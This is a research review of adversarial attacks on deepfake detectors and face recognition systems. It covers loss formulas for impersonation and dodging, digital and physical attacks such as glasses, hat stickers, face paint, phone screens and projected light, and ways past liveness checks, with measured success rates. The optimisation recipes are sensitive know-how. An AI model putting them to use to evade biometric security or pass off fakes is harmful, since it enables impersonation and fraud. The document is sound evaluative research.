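If detectors are easy to attack because they rely on faint traces, a detector that relies on the content of an image should be harder to attack. UnivFD is a good test of this idea. It uses CLIP, a foundation model that learned general visual features by matching hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions, and adds only a small classifier to separate real images from fake ones.

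Diao and colleagues altered images to fool one detector, CNNSpot, and then tested them on others. Only 1.7% of the fakes passed as real on UnivFD, compared with 85.8% to 100% on four detectors that rely on texture, gradients or frequencies. The overall success rate against UnivFD was higher, at 16.6%, because it also counts the 31.5% of real images that UnivFD labeled fake once they were altered. Those errors don't help a forger, but they might help someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo.

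The protection depends on which surrogate the attacker chooses. Diao and colleagues also ran white-box PGD against versions of UnivFD they had hardened with adversarial training. One version classified 95.5% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Small changes can therefore add up along some directions in CLIP's features, as they can in other networks' features, but a perturbation computed on CNNSpot does not follow those directions. CLIP's parameters are public, so an attacker can easily build a closer surrogate. Abdullah and colleagues used a version of CLIP as their surrogate.

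Other detectors, such as AEROBLADE and DIRE, pass an image through part or all of a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion, and measure how closely the model reproduces it. The model tends to reproduce generated images with smaller errors than real photos. Transfer attacks from CNNSpot reduced average precision, a score that rewards ranking fakes above real images, from 80.0% to 43.1% for AEROBLADE and from 100% to 40.8% for DIRE. AEROBLADE has no training stage, so it cannot have overfitted to a set of fakes, but noise can still disturb the small error it measures. The kind of feature UnivFD uses probably protected it in these tests more than its use of a large pretrained model did.

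### Failures that need no attack

Even without an attack, a detector can miss most fakes from generators it wasn't trained on. Diao and colleagues trained CNNSpot's network on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tested it on images from other generators. It detected 99.6% of fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 24.7% of those from Midjourney and 0.2% of those from BigGAN, an older GAN. It recognised more than 99% of real photos throughout, so it was labelling most unfamiliar images as real.

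A detector can look robust to attack even when it is useless at spotting fakes. On the BigGAN images, a transfer attack against the same detector had a success rate of only 6.2%. That rate covers only images the detector had classified correctly, and nearly all of those were real photos, which the attack seldom caused the detector to label as fake. Diao and colleagues conclude that it is futile to test robustness on images where a detector is already inaccurate.

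Compression can help a fake evade detection but can also weaken some attacks, which makes an attack's own effect hard to measure. Carlini and Farid note that resizing, cropping or recompressing an image often lowers a detector's detection rate by more than ten percentage points. In Diao and colleagues' tests, transfer attacks weakened as JPEG quality fell, while white-box attacks hardly changed. A fair test would compress each fake the same way with and without the perturbation and compare the results.

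Attackers can also exploit a detector's ordinary errors, which is easier than perturbing an image. Suppose a social network checks profile pictures with a detector that catches 90% of fakes. As Carlini and Farid point out, a person who only needs some convincing face can keep uploading new ones until one passes, which takes ten attempts on average. Perturbations matter most to someone who needs a particular image or video to pass.

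### How current detectors fare

Developers still seldom test detectors against deliberate attacks. In *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reviewed detection methods with public code, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, and found too little testing of adversarial robustness throughout.

Shahjahan and colleagues ran some of the missing tests. They used seven detectors from 2024 and 2025, with their developers' published parameters, on the images that Abdullah and colleagues had made with altered generators. They left out attacks that add noise, including StatAttack and the images in the RAID benchmark, because noise can visibly lower the quality of a picture. Three detectors did no better than guessing, with accuracies between 48.7% and 50.0%. Three others scored between 54.8% and 66.0%. One of these, CO-SPY, reached only 61.8% even though it combines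 the content of an image with pixel-level traces. The best detector, D³, scored 81.9%.

Shahjahan and colleagues compare these results with the accuracies that the detectors' developers had reported. For example, the accuracy of a detector called FIRE fell from 100% to 50%. However, the earlier figures come from different images, so the difference combines the effects of the attack and of an unfamiliar generator.

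For D³, the strongest of the seven detectors, we can separate the effect of the attack from that of the generator, because Shahjahan and colleagues also tested it on the rest of Abdullah and colleagues' collection. Its accuracy on ordinary images from StyleCLIP, the generator behind the attacked set, was 80.8%, slightly lower than under attack. Its lowest accuracy on any set was 68.6%, on images from a generator with a common stylistic add-on that makes pictures sharper. Its lowest on any adversarial set was 75.2%. However, the adversarial images were optimised against surrogate models, and these tests did not include an attack computed on D³'s own parameters.

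## How can a digital photo be made to hide or imitate an identity?

To fool a face recogniser, an attacker alters a photo so that its embedding moves away from one stored embedding, to hide an identity, or towards another, to imitate one. An attack on a deepfake detector changes the predicted label instead, which isn't possible here because the people enrolled in a recogniser are not classes from its training.

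An image classifier gives each picture one label, so forcing a wrong label also removes the right one. A face verification system decides separately whether each pair of faces matches. The same photo can therefore match two different people, and an attack that makes it match someone else (impersonation) may not stop it from matching the person it shows (dodging).

### Losses on embeddings

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, write the two goals as squared distances between embeddings of length one. Let x′ be the altered photo, s the attacker's original photo and t a photo of the person to imitate:

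impersonation loss: Lᵢ = ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖²

dodging loss: L_d = −‖f(x′) − f(s)‖²

The attacker minimises either loss with PGD or a similar method. The losses have the same purpose as the cosine formulas given earlier. An attacker who wants both effects minimises λLᵢ + L_d, where λ is the weight given to impersonation.

Suppose a face recognition system uses embeddings of three numbers, and its threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.342, the cosine of 70 degrees. The attacker's stored embedding is (1, 0, 0), and a new photo gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their similarity is 0.60, an angle of about 53 degrees, so the system reports a match. If a perturbation turns the new embedding 17 degrees further away, to about (0.34, 0.94, 0), the similarity drops to 0.340 and the system no longer reports a match.

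Now suppose the attacker wants to pass for someone whose embedding is (0, 0, 1). Turning the photo's embedding just over 20 degrees towards that person's gives about (0.56, 0.75, 0.34), which is enough for a match. But the similarity to the attacker's own record is still 0.56, so the system matches the photo to both people. To match only the other person, the embedding has to turn by about 25 degrees.

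Zhou and colleagues found that real recognisers can match an altered photo to both the attacker and the person being impersonated. They computed impersonation attacks on a small network called MobileFace, with a perturbation budget of 10/255, using photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of web photos. They set each threshold at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.001, meaning the system wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people. On MobileFace itself, 99.2% of the altered photos also stopped matching the attacker, compared with 18.2% on FaceNet and 2.2% on a larger network called IR152.

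*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) reports the same split in tests of an iterated form of FGSM with momentum. On ArcFace, which the attack had full access to, every altered photo matched the target person and only 6.3% still matched the source. On MobileFace, which the attack had not used, 97.6% matched the target and 96.6% matched both the target and the source.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues first compute a perturbation with the combined loss. They then replace the smallest pixel changes, which contribute least, with changes that favour dodging. On FaceNet, this doubled the dodging rate from 18.2% to 36.4% without reducing the average impersonation rate on unseen models.

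### Why hiding is usually easier than imitating

An impersonator's embedding has to land in a tiny region. If embeddings have 512 numbers, fewer than one in a hundred trillion randomly chosen directions lie within 70 degrees of a given face. Real embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide to the difficulty. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), dodging should in theory also need smaller changes to the face than impersonation.

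The low dodging rates on unseen models do not contradict this, since Zhou and colleagues built those images chiefly to impersonate. How far the embedding must turn to dodge also depends on the reference photo. Two ordinary photos of one person might start at a similarity of 0.60, or about 53 degrees apart, so the embedding must turn by another 17 degrees to reach a threshold of 70. The dodging loss above compares the altered photo with its own original, where the similarity starts at 1, so the embedding must turn by the full 70 degrees.

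*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) describes attacks that adjust the settings of a face synthesiser. Impersonation worked when the attacker and victim had similar attributes, because the attacker's face was already close to matching the victim's. Attempts at evasion failed because the gallery of known faces included the attacker's own, which was still a strong match for the altered image.

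A dodging attack can succeed even when any friend would still recognise the person at once. People rely on visible features such as the shape of the eyes and the outline of the face, which faint noise does not noticeably change. The same noise can greatly change the direction of the embedding, because thousands of tiny changes add up inside the network. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes a single image that looks like one person to human viewers, but that the software matches to a second person and does not match to a third. In a simple version of the test, altered photos of Albert Einstein matched a randomly chosen person in all ten trials.

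### Bounded pixel noise

The oldest family of attacks adds noise to a photo up to a set limit, and only that limit keeps the face looking natural. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, use this method for dodging, or avoiding recognition. Their software increases the distance between the altered photo's embedding and that of a different, enrolled photo of the same person. Using a different photo is closer to real use than comparing the altered photo with its original.

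JPEG compression mainly removes fine detail, so Zhang and colleagues looked for coarser perturbations. They trained one surrogate model on adversarial examples, which made it rely more on coarse patterns, and a second the same way but less intensively, to cover medium-sized patterns. They then used both models' gradients to create the perturbation. Against one MobileFace model on LFW, heavy JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate only from 96.9% to 95.9%.

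The attack was much more successful with a larger budget. Across nine target models, the strongest version had a success rate of 79.5% to 96.2% on LFW photos at 16/255, but only 19.8% to 68.6% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues define success as the fall in the share of photos recognised correctly. The easiest target was trained on the same photos as the surrogates. A change of 16/255 can also leave visible grain on skin.

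### Networks that produce the perturbation in one pass

PGD has to run afresh for each photo. A generator network can learn the task once and then emit a perturbation almost immediately. Huang et al. trained one on about 455,000 photos of 10,575 people. It takes a source photo s and a target photo t and adds its output to the source. Averaged over several surrogate recognisers, training rewards a high value of

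cos(f(x′), f(t)) + η · cos(f(x′), f(s))

Unusually, the second term, which has a small weight η, keeps the photo similar to its source. Huang et al. want one image to match two people, so that a photo registered under one name would let both of them in, as a morphed photo can.

Three other loss terms keep the face looking natural. The first comes from a second network trained to distinguish the altered faces from real ones, as in any GAN. The second adds a penalty when the total change exceeds a set size, and the third adds one when the structural similarity (SSIM) to the source falls below a chosen minimum, which is 0.92 in the final version.

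Huang et al. tested 1,000 pairs of people from LFW. CosFace, a recogniser the generator had not trained against, accepted 94.4% of the images as the target at a threshold of 0.246, which corresponds to a false acceptance rate of 0.001. It matched 93.9% to both people in the pair. Each image took a quarter of a second on a laptop, compared with nearly two minutes for Sibling-Attack, a strong iterative method. But training the generator took five and a half days. The attack often failed when the two people differed in gender or skin tone.

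### Patches confined to part of the face

Another approach leaves most of the photo untouched and allows large changes inside a small region, such as glasses, a hat or the area around the nose. If the mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · δ

The attacker optimises the patch's content δ with the same embedding losses. Changes inside the mask are not tightly limited, because the patch is not meant to be invisible. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes AT3D as adjusting the coefficients of a three-dimensional face model rather than just a flat pattern. This restricts the patch to facial shapes and textures instead of arbitrary noise.

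Huang et al. ran a digital version of AT3D that covered the glasses area and the nose. On the same LFW pairs and at the same threshold, CosFace accepted 67.0% of the images as the target, and another recogniser, SphereFace, accepted 41.7%. A person checking an uploaded photo would probably notice the patch's clearly visible edges. Its designers mainly intended it to be printed and worn, so a digital test doesn't show it at its best.

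### Makeup transfer

An attacker can change a face photo substantially, and people may still see it as natural if the adversarial pattern passes for makeup. The attacker creates the pattern by combining an impersonation loss, which moves the face closer to the target identity, with a style loss, which moves the makeup closer to a makeup photo or a text description.

The amount of makeup affects both the attack's success and the photo's appearance. *Adv-CPG* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) compared several methods on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photos, with FaceNet's threshold at 0.409. With no attack, FaceNet accepted 1.06% of the photos as the target. Adv-Makeup, which changes only the eye shadow, raised this to 1.37%. DiffAM, which uses a diffusion model to copy makeup from a reference photo, reached 62.99%.

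DiffAM did worse when Huang et al. tested it on LFW. CosFace accepted 38.2% of DiffAM's images at the stricter threshold. The dataset and target model also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

*Adversarial Camouflage* notes that researchers have studied adversarial makeup mainly for impersonation, and criticises one such attack because each user must repeat the whole optimisation. *Phantom* (2026) says that makeup methods offer little control over which parts of the face change.

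### Edits in latent space and text-guided portraits

An attacker can also have a generator redraw a photo rather than add something to it. CLIP2Protect searches StyleGAN's latent space for a face that wears the makeup described in a text prompt and matches the target. Adv-Diffusion alters a diffusion model's internal representation of the photo. In both methods, the generator's training keeps the result looking like a normal face, while the embedding loss changes the identity.

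Wang and colleagues' Adv-CPG goes further and creates a new portrait from a face photo and a prompt such as "in the park". A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps, and the attack intervenes twice. The software first feeds the target's embeddings into the layers that guide the picture. Then, at each step, it estimates the finished portrait and computes the gradient of the portrait's similarity to the target:

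g = ∇F(estimated portrait, target photo)

The method shifts the image slightly in the direction g before the next step. Without this second intervention, the average success rate on CelebA-HQ fell from 79.3% to 71.0%. Without the first, it fell to 56.0%. Features from the original photo and a detailed text description of the face are meant to preserve the person's appearance.

Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *ADV-TGD*, edit an existing photo. For each pair of people they train a small add-on to Stable Diffusion, leaving the rest of the model fixed. A soft mask restricts the edit to the face, and the software blends the result into the original background. The training loss includes three terms computed on embeddings, where τ is the recogniser's threshold and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero:

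- target: [τ + Δ − cos(f(x′), f(t))]₊
- source: [cos(f(x′), f(s)) − m]₊
- direction: 1 − cos(f(x′) − f(s), f(t) − f(s))

The target term has no further effect once the match exceeds the threshold by a margin Δ. The source term penalises similarity to the original person above m, whereas AdvFaceGAN rewards similarity to that person. The direction term favours a straight move from the original identity to the target. A text term, added late in the process, compares the face with a description. In a test on CelebA-HQ with IR152 as the target model, removing the source term lowered the success rate from 91.0% to 84.6%, and removing the direction term lowered it to 86.2%.

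The table below compares the attack families on CelebA-HQ at a FAR of 0.01. The target model was hidden from the attacks, which used gradients from surrogate models. The last row comes from Ahmadieh and Karimian, and the other rows come from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Kind of change | Accepted as target by IR152 | Accepted as target by FaceNet | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 4.6% | 1.1% | – |
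| PGD | Pixel noise | 41.9% | 19.6% | 0.857 |
| TIP-IM | Pixel noise | 41.3% | 39.1% | 0.924 |
| Adv-Hat | Patch | 5.0% | 4.9% | – |
| Adv-Makeup | Eye shadow | 12.7% | 1.4% | 0.985 |
| CLIP2Protect | Makeup through a GAN | 47.6% | 42.6% | 0.603 |
| DiffAM | Makeup through diffusion | 65.1% | 63.0% | 0.886 |
| Adv-Diffusion | Diffusion edit | 52.8% | 35.0% | 0.805 |
| Adv-CPG | Text-guided portrait | 77.0% | 63.5% | 0.898 |
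| Adv-TGD | Text-guided edit | 90.6% | 63.4% | 0.981 |

Text-guided methods work best against IR152, but DiffAM, which adds makeup, works about as well against FaceNet. Adv-TGD averaged 85.9% across all four target models and two datasets. These methods can change a face far more freely than a noise attack can, since they may redraw the nose or jaw.

### When the face changes, did the recogniser make a mistake?

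When an attack adds only bounded noise to a photo, people still see the original person, so a match to someone else is clearly an error. This is less clear when the face has visibly changed. When Huang et al. trained their generator without the limits on its changes, it replaced the source face with the target's, so matching the resulting image to the target would be correct.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an image that keeps the label most people gave the original, makes the model give a different one, and looks about as unmodified as real images do. For faces, the label would be the person's identity. A picture that people also take for the target is therefore excluded, even if the recogniser accepts it with high confidence, because it has not kept its original label.

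Other definitions are looser. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image, so the complete face replacement would be a success. Papers on face attacks usually use a similar rule. The source label stays fixed, and success depends only on whether the recogniser accepts the image as the target.

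Both text-guided methods have this problem. Wang and colleagues require that people still see the original person in the altered portrait, but they show that the facial features move towards the target's as the attack gets stronger. In Ahmadieh and Karimian's examples, the jawline, eye shape and skin texture gradually come to resemble the target's. Some of the successes may therefore be partial face swaps, and the success rates do not distinguish these from cases in which only the recogniser was wrong.

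The distinction matters less to a system's owner. If an attacker gets in with a perfect digital likeness of an employee, the security check has failed, even though the recogniser compared the faces correctly. But this is little evidence of whether the recogniser is sensitive to changes that people would ignore, and a more robust network might not prevent the attack.

Edits meant for dodging, such as heavy makeup or a redrawn jaw, may hide someone from software simply because they also make the person hard for people to recognise. That would defeat the purpose for someone who wants to share a recognisable photo without being tracked, which is a use many of these papers propose.

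### How papers measure identity and naturalness

The thresholds behind these success rates are too lenient for most access-control systems. IR152's threshold in the table is a cosine similarity of 0.167, or an angle of about 80 degrees. At a FAR of 0.01, the system is set to accept one in 100 strangers. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports that thresholds inherited from earlier work bias dodging and impersonation results in opposite directions.

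Some photos also match the target without any attack. MobileFace matched 13.3% of Wang and colleagues' unaltered CelebA-HQ photos to the target, although its nominal false match rate was 1%. Both text-guided studies used 1,000 pairs per dataset, but Ahmadieh and Karimian drew the targets from only five people, so one face that resembles many others could shift the result. Their formula also measures similarity to the target photo used in the attack, and other photos of the same person might match less well.

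Searching a gallery is a harder test than verification. Wang and colleagues put 500 people from LFW in a gallery and altered other photos to imitate them. The target came first in 34.6% of searches on average and among the top five in 61.4%. The average success rate for verification, measured on other datasets, was 79.7%.

Measures of naturalness have a different weakness, which is that they do not identify the person. Besides SSIM, papers usually report two others:

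- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel change in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes.
- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of a whole set of altered photos with those of real ones, and lower values mean the sets are more alike.

A set of perfect face swaps could get an excellent FID even if every picture showed the wrong person. SSIM can also stay high when the face has a new identity, because unchanged areas raise the score and Ahmadieh and Karimian's mask leaves the background almost unchanged. When they edited the entire image instead, this severely distorted the background, but the SSIM was still 0.958.

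The scores don't reliably predict what people notice either. Huang et al. treat changes to an image as hard to see when the PSNR is above 30 decibels. TIP-IM scored 33.2 in Wang and colleagues' comparison, yet *Phantom* describes TIP-IM's noise as perceptible.

Asking people is more reliable, but the answer depends on the question. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), workers judged generated images of scenes and objects. Their majority vote matched the true category for 99.2% of the adversarial images, and they judged these real almost as often as unaltered generated images. Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. They asked 346 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much photos of everyday objects looked modified. All six attacks failed the test, which required the average ratings for an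 attack's images and for real photos to be within 0.2 points of each other.

Neither study used faces, and neither question would establish whether an altered portrait still shows the same person. Researchers could test this by showing volunteers the altered photo beside other photos of the source and the target and asking which person it shows. They could ask separately whether the photo looks edited, since a face can look genuine and still belong to the wrong person.

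## Do attacks on face recognisers work in front of a real camera?

The attacks described so far alter an image file, but someone standing at a door camera can only change what the camera sees. Researchers have tried printed glasses, stickers on hats, face paint, phone screens and coloured light. Several of these attacks work, though often less well than in simulation. Most tests involved a few cooperative people in controlled conditions.

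### What a pattern has to survive

A printer or projector makes the computed pattern physical, and a camera turns it back into pixels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 papers in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* and explained that both steps lose information. The amount lost depends on the printer, the paper, the camera, the lighting, the viewing angle and the distance.

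Faint noise does not survive being printed and captured by a camera. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a recogniser digitally by changing each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as large. Physical attacks therefore make big changes to a small area, such as glasses frames.

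*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) introduced PadvFace, a sticker attack that simulates the whole route from printer to recogniser. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the image that reaches the recogniser is

x′ = B((1 − M) · x + M · A(C(p)))

p is the pattern and x is the photo of the face. C simulates the colour errors of printing and photography, A bends and positions the sticker, M marks the area the sticker covers, and B varies the pose and lighting of the whole face. The attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT) with random versions of these steps.

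Different attacks combine several remedies:

- Pose and expression vary, so the software looks for one pattern that works on many photos of the wearer.
- Glasses slip and stickers sit askew, so it shifts and rotates the pattern slightly at random.
- Lighting and distance change, so it varies the brightness and size.
- The recogniser crops and re-aligns the face, so the simulation includes that step, with small random errors.
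- Cameras capture sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels poorly, so a smoothness term penalises them.
- Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so a printability term penalises the colours they miss.

The smoothness term is called total variation:

TV(p) = sum over all pixels of √(a² + b²)

where a and b are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. The non-printability score of a single colour q is

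NPS(q) = product of |q − c| over all printable colours c

This is zero if q matches any printable colour, and large if q is far from all of them. To find out which colours were printable, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette and photographed it. For impersonation, they then solved

minimise (sum of L(x + p) over photos x of the wearer) + κ₁ · TV(p) + κ₂ · NPS(p)

where L is low when the recogniser names the target, NPS(p) adds up the scores of all the pixels, and κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each term.

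### The eyeglass experiment

To test the method, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned frames on an inkjet printer, at about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them onto real glasses, which three of the four authors wore. They had full access to the two networks they attacked, one of which could recognise ten people and the other 143, including the three wearers. Unlike the recognisers described earlier, these networks assigned each face a name from a fixed list, so dodging succeeded if any name other than the wearer's came first.

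The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photos. In the first session, the wearers did not have the patterned frames on, and the networks identified them correctly in every photo. The attacks were computed from these photos. Each wearer then had one session for each of four attacks.

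| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person imitated | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

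The last column counts only photos in which the network's confidence passed a threshold, as an access system would probably require. With this threshold, the average impersonation rate falls from 68% to 54%, and two of the six attacks fail completely. When the researchers drew the frames onto photos digitally, every impersonation of this kind had worked on both networks.

Wearer C never avoided recognition by the ten-person network with the standard frames, which covered about 6% of the image, so he needed larger ones that covered 10%. He was the only person in that network's training photos who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

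Each percentage comes from many photos of one person in one session, so it measures how reliably one pair of frames worked for that wearer. Three wearers are too few to show how well the method would work for other people. The researchers also attacked a commercial service, but only with digital images.

It is unclear whether bystanders would notice the glasses. Sharif and colleagues wanted them to look like ordinary eyewear but left testing this with human observers to later work. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which proposes an infrared attack, describes the glasses as conspicuous enough to make people suspicious. Sharif's team used generator networks to design the frames in a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018).

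### Hats, stickers and printed faces

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, had full access to ArcFace, a more modern recogniser, and attacked it with a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. Their software curves and tilts the sticker and places it on a large photo of the face before shrinking the photo to ArcFace's 112 × 112 crop. Pasting the sticker onto the small crop would give its edges the wrong colours, because shrinking a photo blends neighbouring pixels. The objective includes the smoothness term but omits the printability term, which made no difference in their tests.

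Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, each with their own sticker. Komkov and Petiushko also photographed everyone in the same hat without a sticker, to separate the sticker's effect from the hat's. The sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's reference photo by more than 0.5 for everyone except the two children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate, because it would depend on the threshold for a match. The lowest ArcFace threshold they cite is 0.328, at a false acceptance rate of 10%. Nine of the ten people ended with similarity scores of 0.2 or below, so even a system that lenient would have failed to recognise them.

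Many of the stickers looked like raised eyebrows. They worked best low on the face, so the participants pulled their hats down to their eyes. Four of the ten participants also posed with their heads at different angles and in different light. Komkov and Petiushko report that a single sticker works across these conditions. They did not attempt impersonation.

PadvFace handles changing conditions more systematically. Some conditions make the attack harder than others, so PadvFace optimises the sticker through a curriculum of simulated conditions instead of treating them all alike.

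A flat sticker also fits a curved face poorly. In the physical version of AT3D, the attacker 3D-prints a textured mesh and wears it on the face. The software renders the mesh as a camera would see it, which makes it more effective from different angles. *Adversarial Camouflage* says AT3D can evade both recognisers and anti-spoofing checks but needs specialised printing and a precise fit. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites AT3D as one of only four attacks that researchers tried on complete systems, such as phone unlocking and payment apps, in uncontrolled conditions.

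### Projected and infrared light

An attacker can project a pattern onto a face with light instead of printing it. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a projection attack that researchers tested on 50 people, a large group for this field. The attack exposed weaknesses in two open-source recognisers and one commercial one. But the attacker needs a projector aimed at the face, and anyone nearby can see the pattern. Wang and colleagues describe a version that alternates projected frames so quickly that the eye blends them and hardly sees the pattern.

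People can't see infrared light, but many camera sensors can detect it. Attackers have mounted infrared lamps on hats and visors to disturb the features a recogniser relies on, though modern cameras often have filters that block infrared. Wang and colleagues consider the method better suited to dodging than to impersonation, because the lamps produce separate spots of light, while imitating someone requires continuous changes to the shape of the face.

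### Face paint and phone screens

Most of these attacks require a new pattern for each wearer. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) instead looks for painted stripes or chevrons that work on any face. The software varies only their width, angle and colours, so that people can copy the pattern by hand. Three painters applied one random and two optimised patterns to 20 people, taking five to ten minutes for each. The researchers photographed the people with and without paint, from two distances and with the head in five positions, and ran the 1,120 photos through ten recognisers.

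Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with the random pattern and 80.2% with the best optimised one. Most of the drop therefore came from optimising the pattern, not from the paint. Accuracy fell to 48.7% on one version of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on all three vision transformers.

The attack worked much better in simulation. When the researchers used an image generator to add the best pattern to existing photos, average accuracy was only 26.2%. The real photos were sharp and evenly lit, which makes recognition easier. The paint still pushed similarity scores towards the threshold, so a stricter system would have rejected more of the photos. Several participants said their phones would not unlock while they wore an optimised pattern, which is consistent with this, but the researchers did not measure how often it happened.

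Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested patches on a commercial face recognition camera without access to its model. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths, and the screen showed a pattern computed on three open recognisers. Each volunteer tried five patterns five times, for 125 trials per method. The camera failed to return the right identity in 56% of trials with a smoothed pattern and 48% with an unsmoothed one. With three earlier patch methods, shown the same way, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials.

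Leonenkova and colleagues expected smoothing to matter less on a screen than on paper, so the better result for the smoothed pattern is surprising. With five volunteers, though, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. A phone in front of the mouth also hides part of the face, whatever the screen shows. They report that people were still "correctly detected" behind a blank screen or a random pattern, but give no rate.

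### Getting past a check for a live person

A plain photo of the right person already matches that person's record, with no adversarial pattern at all. Many systems therefore add presentation attack detection (PAD), a check that the camera is looking at a live person and not a print, mask or screen. To impersonate someone, an attacker has to satisfy two conditions with the same image:

cos(f(x′), f(v)) > τ and s(x′) > σ

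Here v is a photo of the person to imitate, s is the PAD model's score for a live face, and τ and σ are the two thresholds. A printed portrait easily meets the first condition but is less likely to meet the second. The reverse is roughly true for someone wearing patterned glasses, although the paper or plastic on the face may also trigger the PAD check.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe an attack called AdvColor in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*. It shines coloured light on a printed portrait so that the presentation attack detection (PAD) model takes it for a live face. The target system then checks the image quality and compares the face with its records. The prints came from a dataset of 50 people, and nobody posed in person.

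The PAD model accepted 7% of the prints without the coloured light and 96% with it, in the best arrangement of lamp and camera. Cao and colleagues give an overall success rate of 88%, but by their written definition this counts only photos that had already passed the first two checks. If they calculated it that way, the whole system accepted at most about 84%.

The attacker has to consider all the checks together. In the simulations, colours chosen only to fool the presentation attack detection (PAD) model did so every time, but the overall success rate was 29%. When the objective also rewarded image quality, the overall rate rose to about 94%.

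AdvColor did much worse on two commercial PAD models, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photos. Cao and colleagues chose the colours at random for this test, so a tailored attack might do better. But the commercial systems also had other safeguards, such as requiring photos to include the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper.

### Ghost Attack: one reflection against three models

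Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, aimed at a recogniser, a PAD model and a morph detector, which looks for pictures that blend two faces. They borrowed a nineteenth-century stage illusion called Pepper's ghost. An angled sheet of glass between the camera and the attacker reflects another person's face from a screen, and the camera records a mixture:

captured image = (1 − R) · attacker's face + R · reflected face

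R is the share of light the glass reflects, about 9% in the experiment. A brighter screen makes the ghost stronger. The researchers displayed photos of 100 people on a laptop, filmed the laptop with and without reflections, and took 8,482 frames from the videos, so this test also involved no live people.

The table shows how often five recognisers accepted a frame as the reflected person or as a third person who was in neither picture, at two false match rate (FMR) settings.

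| Recogniser | Reflected person, 5% FMR | Third person, 5% FMR | Reflected person, 1% FMR | Third person, 1% FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.04% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka highlight a success rate of nearly 33% against ArcFace, but most of those matches were to a third person. Such matches do not help an attacker who needs to pass as a particular employee, and some may be ordinary false matches caused by the lenient thresholds. The attack was better at hiding people than at impersonating a specific person. At the 5% setting, four of the recognisers matched the person on the laptop every time when there was no reflection, but in only 56% to 62% of frames from the attack videos.

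Testing single frames may underestimate the risk, because a camera captures many frames. At the stricter setting, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos.

The PAD results are weaker than they look because the models were already failing without the attack. All the frames showed a face on a laptop screen, which PAD should reject, but the three models accepted 90% to 95% of the frames with no reflection as live. They accepted 80%, 88% and 96% of the frames with strong reflections, so the reflection lowered the acceptance rate for two of them.

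Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained their own four morph detectors because they could not obtain the established ones. These detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the attacked frames at a setting that allowed 3% false alarms.

The results cover each kind of model separately and don't include the share of frames that got past all three. If the models failed independently, an attacker facing buffalo_l at the stricter setting would pass as the reflected person in about 1% to 4% of frames, depending on the other two models. They probably don't fail independently, because a stronger reflection that helps fool the recogniser can also make the PAD model more likely to reject the image.

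### Does it matter that people can see the attack?

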